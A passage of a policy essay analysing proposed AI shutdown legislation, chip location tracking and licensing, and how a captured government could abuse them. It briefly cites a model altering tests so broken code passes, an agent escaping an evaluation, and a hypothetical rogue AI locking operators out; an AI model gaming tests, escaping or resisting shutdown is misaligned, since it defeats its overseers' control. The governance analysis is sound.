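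The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include serious damage, concealment by the AI, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not anyone is hurt. If a programmer asks an AI model to repair a program and the model instead alters the test so that the broken program passes, that arguably fits the definition. With millions of users, something like this may happen every day, so a Secretary looking for a legal reason to act against a company would seldom have to wait long.

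The definition may also not cover the events that the sponsors cite for the bill. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says that the bill addresses the problems behind the June shutdown and the Hugging Face breach. But Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak through testing, the model did what they asked, and nobody reported any damage. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined an OpenAI model with another that the company had not yet released. The bill's testing exemption might therefore cover the breach. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agent escaped. But the draft also exempts "other structured testing" without that limit, and the sponsors kept the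 exemption after the breach became public.

The Secretary alone decides whether to issue an order, and acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. All four officials serve under the same president, so this is close to a control with one signer.

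The Secretary can order anything from the suspension of one account to a complete shutdown, provided that the order is "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Companies must be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's own terms of service. A use pattern might be a series of requests for help in making a nerve agent. It might also be a series of searches of leaked government documents, which a captor could call illegal. The draft requires a covered incident before the Secretary can give an order, but it does not expressly require the suspended user to be connected to that incident. A court might infer that requirement from the word "proportionate", but its ruling would probably come too late for a newspaper working to a deadline.

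This makes the bill much more selective than the June order. It would have let an honest government cut off a foreign hacker without disrupting hundreds of millions of other users, but it would also let a captor cut off one newspaper without losing other users' support.

The bill says the Secretary "may" order a response after a covered incident, but never requires it. Companies must report incidents to the Secretary within 15 days, but the Secretary must report to Congress only after issuing an order. The bill also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. A company friendly with the Secretary could therefore report a serious loss of control, hear nothing back, and carry on without the public learning of it.

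Users would be more likely to learn of an order than they were in June, when they depended on Anthropic to announce it. The company must notify operators and users as far as practicable and explain how the order might affect them, so the newspaper would at least know who was responsible. The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it has been running), which investigators need after a real accident. However, the draft does not define telemetry and lets the Secretary subpoena documents, so a captor might try to obtain records of what the newspaper had asked the model.

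After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company would face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaching the bill's general duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Defying an order for 18 days would cost at most $360 million, less than 0.04% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. A large company could therefore afford the penalties, whether it was resisting an abusive order or keeping a dangerous model running. The Attorney General can also ask a court to step in, and the company would face reputational and political pressure to comply. Its managers would risk less than under export law, because the draft contains no criminal penalties.

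A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but its petition does not suspend the order. The draft sets no end date for an order or for the power itself. It also does not change export law, so if officials found the new procedure inconvenient, they could send another letter like the one in June.

### The arguments over the bill

Lieu mainly argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Among supporters, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law guarantees that a developer can turn off its own system when something goes wrong. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares an off switch to brakes, which let people drive cars fast, and expects customers to prefer developers that can stop their own systems.

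These are good arguments for making companies build and test a switch, but letting the Secretary order them to use it is a separate matter. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show how many would trust a Cabinet member with it. Congress could require the capability and leave the decision to the company. A political captor would then gain much less, though the public would have to rely on a company to switch off its most profitable product. Supporters are right that relying on the company is a weak safeguard, since OpenAI failed to prevent the Hugging Face breach despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

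Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified. The bill answers the first question but is much vaguer about the other two. An "AI system" could mean one version of a model, a whole family of models, or another company's product built on them. The definition of loss of control also gives the Secretary wide discretion over when to order a shutdown. Congress could fix both problems by drafting more carefully.

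The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, and it attributes the push for kill switches to science fiction of this kind. The scenario does show a practical weakness in shutdown orders, since operators who are locked out can't comply unless they have another way to stop the AI, such as cutting the power. The bill requires a technical capability to shut down but leaves the standards for it voluntary. Someone who captured the switch and used it on an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have this problem, because the chatbot wouldn't resist. A badly built switch could therefore still work against a newspaper even if it failed against the kind of runaway AI that was used to justify it.

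The British government rejected a national switch in September 2026 partly because a dangerous model would keep running in other countries. That objection is weaker in the United States. In June, Washington could cut off users around the world because the developer was American, while a British order would have reached only the part of the system inside Britain. This should worry other countries, whose hospitals and banks could lose a model because of an official they can't vote out. But a letter to Anthropic could not have stopped anyone from running a Chinese open-weight model. As those models catch up, an American switch will lose its value as protection faster than it loses its power to silence people who depend on American services.

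### Rewriting the emergency clause

The draft's central clause lets the Secretary order proportionate action after any covered incident, for any length of time. A more capture-resistant version could read:

> (1) If a covered incident endangers life or critical infrastructure, the Secretary shall order the least disruptive action that will contain it.
>
> (2) The Secretary may suspend an account only if its holder helped to cause the incident.
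>
> (3) An order lapses after 24 hours unless two of three independent confirmers approve it in writing, and after 14 days unless a federal court extends it. The Secretary may not issue a second order on the same facts.
>
> (4) Within three days, the Secretary shall apply the order to every covered system that poses the same danger, or publish the reasons for exempting any of them.
>
> (5) Within 30 days, the Secretary shall publish each order, and each covered incident that did not lead to one.

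Saying that the Secretary "shall" act makes it harder for the Secretary to protect a friend. The trigger must then be narrower, or the Secretary would have to act every time a model cheated on a programming test. The people who confirm an order might be a federal judge, a person chosen by state governors, and an expert chosen by the party that does not hold the presidency. After the Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies, a court might reject a veto held by anyone but the judge. Congress could then use three judges instead, though they would have less technical knowledge.

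This version would not delay the initial stop, since one official could still act alone, but for the same reason a captor could stop the model for one day without anyone else's approval.

The delay comes afterwards, when the confirmers have a day to understand the evidence. Suppose each of them has a 10% chance of being unreachable and, independently, a 10% chance of working for a captor who wants the dangerous model to run. Each then has an 81% chance of approving an order that the public needs. The chance that at least two do so is

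3 × 0.81<sup>2</sup> × 0.19 + 0.81<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.905.

About one justified order in ten would therefore lapse after a day, and a dangerous model might start running again. But a captor who became Secretary would need two corrupt and reachable confirmers to keep an abusive order in force beyond the first day, and the chance of that is only about 2.3%. Giving the confirmers three days would make justified orders less likely to lapse but would triple the time that a captor could act alone.

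The rule on comparable systems also has drawbacks. Three days is not long to test every rival model, and an honest Secretary who stops one model for a good reason may have to stop several, cutting off many more people. In June, the rule would have forced the government either to restrict the other models that could reproduce Amazon's findings or to explain publicly why Anthropic's models were different.

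If this clause had governed the June order, two confirmers would have had to read the Amazon report by Saturday evening. The models would have stayed off if the confirmers had found the weapon that Sacks described, but if they had found what Anthropic described, customers would have had both models back that night instead of on July 1. Congress would also have to bar officials from using export law to shut down models at home. Otherwise, a Secretary who could not get two signatures could ask Commerce to order the shutdown by letter under that law.

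## Tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely

An American order to a developer has no effect on copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold, or on a laboratory in a country where such orders have no force. Controls on chips could reach both. These controls range from monitoring, which only shows who is using a lot of computing power, to remote shutdown, which would let an official in one country disable computers in another.

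### Reporting large training runs

Compute reporting rules require developers or cloud companies to tell a regulator when they use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 29,000 chips would take about 100 days to reach the threshold. A university with 100 such chips would need 79 years, so the threshold exempts nearly everyone.

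A captor who reads the reports learns which companies are training large models, and when. The captor could pass a developer's plans to a rival, or time an export order like the one in June for the week before a release, though the information alone isn't enough to stop a run. Leaks of trade secrets are irreversible, and Sastry and colleagues count them among the main risks of governing AI through compute. If an ally of the captor fails to report a run, outsiders may still notice its chips and electricity use.

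They also warn that better algorithms and hardware will weaken these controls, because a fixed threshold will then miss more dangerous models. A captor with the authority to lower the threshold could make university laboratories report too.

### Measuring where a chip is

A controller can use location checks to find out where chips are, even if their owners report nothing. The usual method relies on the time a signal takes to travel, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. GPS would not work because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

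A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, since cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay, so the check gives only a maximum distance.

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not on the mainland. A reply after 25 milliseconds would not rule out the mainland, because it allows for a distance of 2,500 km. Each reply time defines a circle around a landmark that must contain the chip, so using several landmarks narrows the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location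 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers about twice the area of Greater London.

A captor who runs these checks learns that a particular chip is switched on, roughly where it is and, after some months, whether it has moved. The checks don't show what the chip is computing or who is renting it. The location is usually too rough to identify a building, unless the region has only one large data centre. The checks add little to a government's power at home, where it can already look up planning permits and electricity contracts. They add more abroad, where the government has no inspectors, though the captor would still need someone there to seize the machines.

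The protection is easier to lose if only one agency sees the results, because that agency can ignore an alarm about a friend's missing chips unnoticed. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, several governments could each run their own landmark servers and compare results. One captured agency could then no longer hide a discrepancy, though all of these governments would know where the chips are, which some owners would dislike.

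### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced American AI chips abroad. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. It now looks likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it when Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators expected to release the text within days.

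Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in June, is a detailed earlier version. Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. It can be separate from the chip, such as regular inspections of the data centre or regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. It can also be a location check using a landmark server. The Secretary may also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user.

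The record would be more useful to a captor than the location checks. It would list who holds America's most advanced AI chips in every foreign country, information that no government could easily compile today. Huizenga's text doesn't require the Secretary to publish the record.

The bill also lets the Secretary vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party". An honest Secretary needs this power, because a chip in Norway is less likely to end up in China than one in a warehouse near a smuggling route. But someone who had captured the office could use it to send inspectors to a cloud company that had displeased the president, while accepting a friendly company's word that none of its chips were missing. The inspections are not very demanding anyway, since the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the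 Chip Security Act*.

A company that the Secretary treated unfairly would struggle to get the decision reversed, because Huizenga's text applies two provisions of existing export law. One keeps much of what exporters tell the government confidential, and the other exempts decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A captor would find it harder to drop a requirement altogether. To waive one, the Secretary must consult three other Cabinet members and send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance.

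Much of the public argument concerns a clause about kill switches. It says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. This wording may still leave the Secretary free to require them. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, which is too strong, at least for the June text.

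Other parts of the text give the Secretary some discretion. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary must study possible improvements to the mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. The Secretary may then require the improvements on chips that companies export or transfer abroad. An operating licence that stops a smuggled chip from working would be one way to prevent unauthorised use. A court might decide that the clause shows Congress did not want such licences, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing "direct or permit" instead of "direct".

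Those words matter more because the officials who make most of the decisions under the bill will probably serve a president who has not been elected yet. If the president signs the bill this month, the first study is due by December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. The last is due by December 2031, and the Secretary has up to two years after each study to impose new requirements.

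### Chips that need permission to run

In January 2024, two research organisations described chips that would need permission to operate. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless it had valid software and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. Kulp and colleagues at RAND set out a similar idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They called it offline licensing, because an owner could load a new licence into a chip that had no internet connection. Both groups had export controls in mind. A smuggled chip would eventually stop working when its licence ran out, so the government could allow more sales abroad.

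The licence is a short digital file that the controller signs with a secret key. The controller could be a regulator, or a chip maker acting on a regulator's instructions. The chip stores a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. Each licence expires on a set date or after a set amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops unless the owner has obtained a new licence by then.

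Choosing how long a licence should last is difficult. With 90-day licences, a data centre that renews the day before a disaster can run for another 89 days, which makes the control too slow for an emergency. With one-hour licences, the controller can stop the data centre within the hour, but a two-hour fault at the signing service would stop every licensed chip in the world. With weekly licences, a dangerous system would run for an average of three and a half days after the controller decides to refuse renewal. Longer licences give an owner who has been wrongly refused renewal more time to go to court before the chips stop.

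Who can do harm depends largely on whether chips run or stop by default. Licensed chips stop unless their license is renewed, so someone who has captured the licensing agency can shut down a critic by not answering a renewal request. The agency can say it is short of staff, and the critic's computers could be off for two weeks before a judge asks for an explanation.

A law could reverse this on paper by requiring the signing service to renew automatically for every chip that passes its location check, unless a named official signs a refusal with reasons. Chips would then keep running if officials did nothing, and every refusal would leave a document to challenge. This would help against a captor who respects the letter of the law, but not against an intruder, or an official willing to unplug the signing service, because the chips would still stop without new signatures.

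The designers could also choose a gentler penalty, such as slowing an unlicensed chip to a tenth of its speed. A hospital could then still use an AI model, though slowly, while a three-month training run would take two and a half years. This would reduce the harm a captor could do to the hospital, but it would also let a dangerous model that was already trained keep running slowly.

A licence that one regulator issues separately for each chip does badly on the four questions. It gives the regulator power over machines in countries its police can't enter, and lets it single out one data centre. The regulator can keep renewing a friend's licence whatever the friend does, and nobody else can restore a licence it has refused. The June export order cut foreign customers off from an American company's service, but this control could stop computers that those customers own.

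### Whether tracking grows into control

Location checks and operating licences both need a chip that can prove its identity and software that owners can't secretly alter. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Transformer, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. To turn tracking into control, a government might only need to add a rule that stops the chip when it loses contact. How easily a software update could add that rule would depend on the chip's design.

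Nvidia has objected to the whole idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber compares putting a switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He writes that a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and notes that Nvidia's chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. These are good arguments against a hidden or compulsory switch, but weak ones against a location check, which needs no switch. The Chip Security Act is also aimed at chips for AI data centres, not for scanners. Reber supports "optional software features, controlled by the user", which he distinguishes from hardware switches.

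The industry has also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who backs the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, the dispute is about whether governments should have this information and what they will ask for next.

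The bill's history is somewhat reassuring on that point, because lobbying and public argument seem so far to have made it less of a control mechanism. An earlier version told the Department of Commerce to consider mechanisms that would check a chip's workload, slow it down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Huizenga's June text mentions them only in the clause about what the law doesn't direct. It also accepts inspections in place of electronic tracking and orders the Secretary to prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks.

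Nvidia plans to make an optional monitoring tool, of the kind Reber had praised, mandatory for some customers. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that helps customers monitor their own chips across data centres. Less than a year later, on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date for the requirement. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from signal delays and operating data (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

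The government is now interested in who uses chips as well as where they are. On November 16 the Department of Commerce announced that foreign data centres would need a licence to supply China-based companies with more processing power than roughly 750 H100 chips provide. The rule took effect three days later. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Nvidia was demanding lists of neoclouds' customers before allocating them any chips. There are good reasons for these checks, since a smuggler who can't move a chip can still rent one, but a captor would find a list of customers more useful than a record of where chips are.

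None of these steps lets anyone turn off a chip. But while demand exceeds supply, a company that decides who gets the next delivery has some control over buyers without any special hardware. A government that could put enough pressure on Nvidia might cut off new chips to a cloud company it dislikes without issuing an order. Foreign governments could try to influence Nvidia too. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described lawmakers' alarm at reports that the company's chief executive had a past relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers who share that alarm should hesitate to make Nvidia the only holder of the tracking data.

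China sees the United States as the likely captor. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and in Transformer's view the tracking bill had added to their concern. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors. China has an interest in discrediting a law meant to keep it from getting advanced chips, and in July 2026 it denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). But a hospital in Brazil that has never smuggled a chip could reasonably have the same worry about the United States.

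Supporters answer that location checks should help foreign buyers. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without them, the government must either restrict exports broadly and push customers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept large-scale smuggling. Location checks would let it approve more sales to honest buyers. But Transformer reports fears that a tracking requirement will drive customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether buyers believe that the checks won't later be used to disable their chips. Chip makers could reassure them by publishing the tracking software, so that buyers can confirm it contains no shutdown command, and by letting owners refuse any update that adds one.

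### Two designs meant to survive capture

Some people want AI chips to have a shutdown mechanism that officials can't use on individual chips. In his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin proposed a hardware scheme to slow AI down worldwide in a crisis. He preferred to start with rules on legal liability and offered the scheme in case they proved too weak. He wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

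Under the scheme, a trusted chip in each industrial AI machine would let the machine keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one body would have no ties to any military. Consumer devices would be exempt. The signatures would not be specific to a device, so the same three would work for every machine. Buterin added that the chips could also require proof that the signatures were public, so that nobody could secretly authorise one data centre while machines elsewhere were shut down.

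*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. This guarantee processor monitors the chip and enforces agreed rules. One rule might block any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations until the model passes a safety test. The processor could then certify, without revealing the model or its training data, that the owner had kept the rule. The design would be open so that outsiders could inspect it. Authorised parties could update the rules.

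The table compares these designs with an ordinary licence, on the assumption that the flexible guarantees begin with one public rule that treats all owners alike.

| Question | One regulator licenses each chip | Buterin's weekly signatures | Flexible guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added power | Can stop any licensed chip, anywhere | One body can stop all machines in the scheme | Small until someone changes the rule |
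| Selectivity | Down to a single chip | None within the scheme | None, unless an update names an owner |
| Lost protection | Regulator can keep a friend running | Small if at least one body is honest | Small for dangers the rule foresaw |
| Reversibility | Only the regulator can restore a licence | All three bodies must sign again | Whoever approves updates must agree |

Buterin's scheme does best on selectivity, but only as long as nearly everyone takes part. A government whose own data centres run on domestic chips without the trusted part could capture one of the three bodies, refuse to sign, and shut down its rivals while its own machines kept running. The threat alone might be enough, because a body that can stop the world's AI in any given week can demand a great deal in return for its signature.

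Accidents are another problem. Suppose each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to deliver its signature in a given week, perhaps because of a strike or a broken computer. Over five years the three bodies must produce 780 signatures, and the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.999<sup>780</sup>, or about 54%. The bodies could publish each signature four weeks early, which would give them time to fix most faults, but a pause would then take at least four weeks to begin.

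The scheme is also too blunt for most emergencies. If one company's model started attacking hospitals, the three bodies could stop it only by stopping every other industrial AI system too, including the ones hospitals use, and honest officials would rarely do that. Buterin's scheme could serve as a last resort against a danger to the whole world, but a government would still want a narrower control for ordinary incidents, and that control would carry the risks of capture.

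Flexible guarantees can be much more precise. They also need no official to act in a crisis, so a captor can't protect a friend by doing nothing. But someone who controls the updates could replace the rule about safety tests with one that allows only models from an approved list to run, and every chip in the system would then enforce it. A rule that nobody can change avoids this, but it will become less effective as developers find ways to train dangerous models with fewer operations.

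A compromise would be to require several countries to sign each update and to publish it 60 days before it takes effect. Owners and journalists would then have time to object to an approved list, but urgent fixes would also have to wait 60 days. The rules could also forbid updates that mention a particular owner, and the guarantee processors could reject any that do. A captor could still target one company by setting a general limit that only that company reaches.

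Petrie and colleagues accept that the hardware would be technically hard to build. Under both designs, the many chips already in use would also lack it. If chip sales doubled every year and every new chip carried the hardware, chips with it would make up half of all chips ever sold after one year, about 88% after three years and 94% after four. Reaching Buterin's target of stopping at least 90% of the world's computing power would therefore take about four years of sales, assuming the chips were equally powerful and stayed in use. Newer chips are faster, which would shorten the wait, but installing the hardware for the first time during a crisis would be too late to help.

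## Licences to train or release powerful models

Chip controls need new hardware, which would take years to spread, but a government can license AI developers as soon as it has a law and some staff. Developers then need permission to train or release a powerful model, so an official can block a model without issuing an order, just by leaving the application unanswered.

### What a licence would cover

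*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), an early, detailed proposal, described licences at two stages. A deployment licence is similar to approval for a new drug. The developer tests the finished model, shows that it meets safety standards, and gets permission to release it widely.

A developer would need a development licence before training a model. Because there would be no model to test yet, the regulator would check that the developer can protect its weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the planned training run. American law already treats some dangerous work this way. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them.

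The argument for licensing training is that a model can do harm before its release. Someone may steal it, or its developer may use it internally and never sell it. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so a licence required only for release would have come too late.

But a development licence also suits a captor better. If a regulator refuses to license a finished model, outsiders can compare the model's test results with those of approved models. If the regulator refuses a training run, there are no results to compare, and customers won't miss a model that was never built.

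Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might overburden developers in 2023, and wanted it only for the riskiest activities. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that industry could bias the rules, and that "corrupt or authoritarian regimes" could abuse the regulator's powers. They suggested rotating staff, relying on independent experts, and making regulators wait before taking jobs in industry. These measures might hinder a company trying to influence the agency, but not a president who appoints its head. Anderljung and colleagues left open the question of what minimum powers a regulator would need.

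### An American licence in all but name

The United States has no law that requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary framework that came from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and it gave several departments 60 days to design the framework. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test of hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". This period ends when the first outside companies get the model, although many accounts wrongly say it runs until public release. The government helps choose those companies.

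The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer doesn't limit other laws, and the order leaves departments' existing powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used export law to require a licence for two Anthropic models.

Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary approach. According to Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA, both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Cooperating did not protect the company, since the order creates no rights that a developer can enforce in court. A formal licence would at least have given Anthropic something to defend, because the government would have had to revoke it and presumably give a reason. HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the review is when a developer that declines it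 risks sudden export controls.

The administration finished the framework on August 1 but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed it with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked which models it covers and who has access to it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*.

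Secrecy helps both companies and politicians capture a licensing system. If the rules are secret, a large company that has seen them can prepare while a newcomer has to guess. A politician can apply a stricter threshold to a critic, who can't check what threshold the government applied to anyone else. Regulators have a good reason to keep the hacking tests themselves secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do misleadingly badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure or the deadlines.

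Choosing trusted partners also allows favouritism. An official could give friendly banks a month's head start with a model that finds flaws in their software, and make an unfriendly bank wait.

### How companies could use licences against rivals

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a government agency to license AI companies. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that licensing would create an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers, though it would also impose harsher duties on established companies.

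Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulations to "unjustly enrich themselves". The popularity of AI regulation may add to the danger. The paper reports public support of 62% to 79% in surveys, so a company can present a rule that hurts its rivals as something the public wants. *Law Proofing the Future* describes this as converting "public fears into private moats".

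The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more that industry influence would produce weak rules or none than that it would produce rules that burden competitors. Both could happen, since a company may fight a licensing law in Congress and then, if the law passes, lobby to make licences expensive for everyone else.

Suppose an application takes six months and costs $20 million in tests and legal fees. That is 1% of the annual budget of a company that spends $2 billion a year, but 20% for a newcomer that spends $100 million. The newcomer also spends $50 million on staff and computers while it waits. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organisations, which could cover the $20 million, but only a firm deadline would limit the cost of waiting.

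### How politicians could use licences against critics

American broadcasting shows how a politician can exploit a licence without revoking it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses individual television and radio stations, usually for eight years at a time. In September 1972, as the Washington Post investigated the Watergate break-in, a White House tape recorded President Nixon predicting "damnable, damnable problems" for the newspaper, whose parent company would need to renew a television licence. Over the next few months, several groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but it spent heavily on lawyers and its share price fell sharply.

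In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks the comedian Jimmy Kimmel had made after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said in an interview that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision, and Carr denied threatening anyone's licence. ABC brought the show back six days later, after a public outcry. The FCC had issued no order, so a court had nothing to overturn.

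An AI developer would be easier to pressure than a broadcaster. A station renews its licence once every eight years, while a developer that releases four major models a year would need 32 approvals in that time. The public would also be less likely to notice. Viewers knew that Kimmel was off the air, but users can't easily tell when a developer has made its model more polite about the government to get a licence.

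China already requires approval before an AI service is released to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that every public AI service must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and the number of filings supports them. But Chinese rules also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so the regulator can use the same process to enforce political conformity, even if reviews are quick.

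Preventing capture by companies and preventing capture by politicians can require opposite measures. Precise, published tests make it harder for a politician to invent a reason to refuse a licence, but companies know more about testing than officials do and will try to shape the tests to suit their own models. Giving officials more discretion makes the rules harder for companies to game but easier for politicians to abuse. Funding involves a similar trade-off, since industry fees make an agency dependent on the companies and annual appropriations make it dependent on politicians.

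### A review agency designed to resist capture

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models. The agency would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body with about 30 staff that has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have outside evaluators check the results, and put its findings in writing. If someone reported an acute danger, it could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and issued a written decision within 30 days. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers often test their own models for months, because the agency would only be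 checking one specific claim against test results it already had.

The remedies would depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency could require a fix and monitoring. For a model that moderately helped attackers, it might require narrower access and more detailed logs. It would temporarily restrict a model with a high-risk ability and weak safeguards, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

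Rasser proposes several defences against capture. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and conflict-of-interest rules would apply. The agency would publish unclassified findings, get its money from Congress instead of industry fees, and use several competing evaluators. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would review its work, and the agency would expire unless Congress renewed it.

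The staggered terms now look like the weakest of these defences. If five leaders served five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a new president would normally need until the third year to appoint a majority. After the Supreme Court's ruling in June, a president could probably dismiss all five on the first day. Published findings and lapsing orders should hold up better, because they depend less on who leads the agency. The expiry date would limit how long a captured agency could last, but it would also give companies a chance to end an honest one by blocking its renewal.

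Rasser's lapse rule covers restrictions, and Congress should apply the same rule to the review before release. If a developer may release its model on day 31 unless the agency has objected, a captor can't block the model by never finishing the review. But a captor could then help a friend release a dangerous model by doing nothing for a month.

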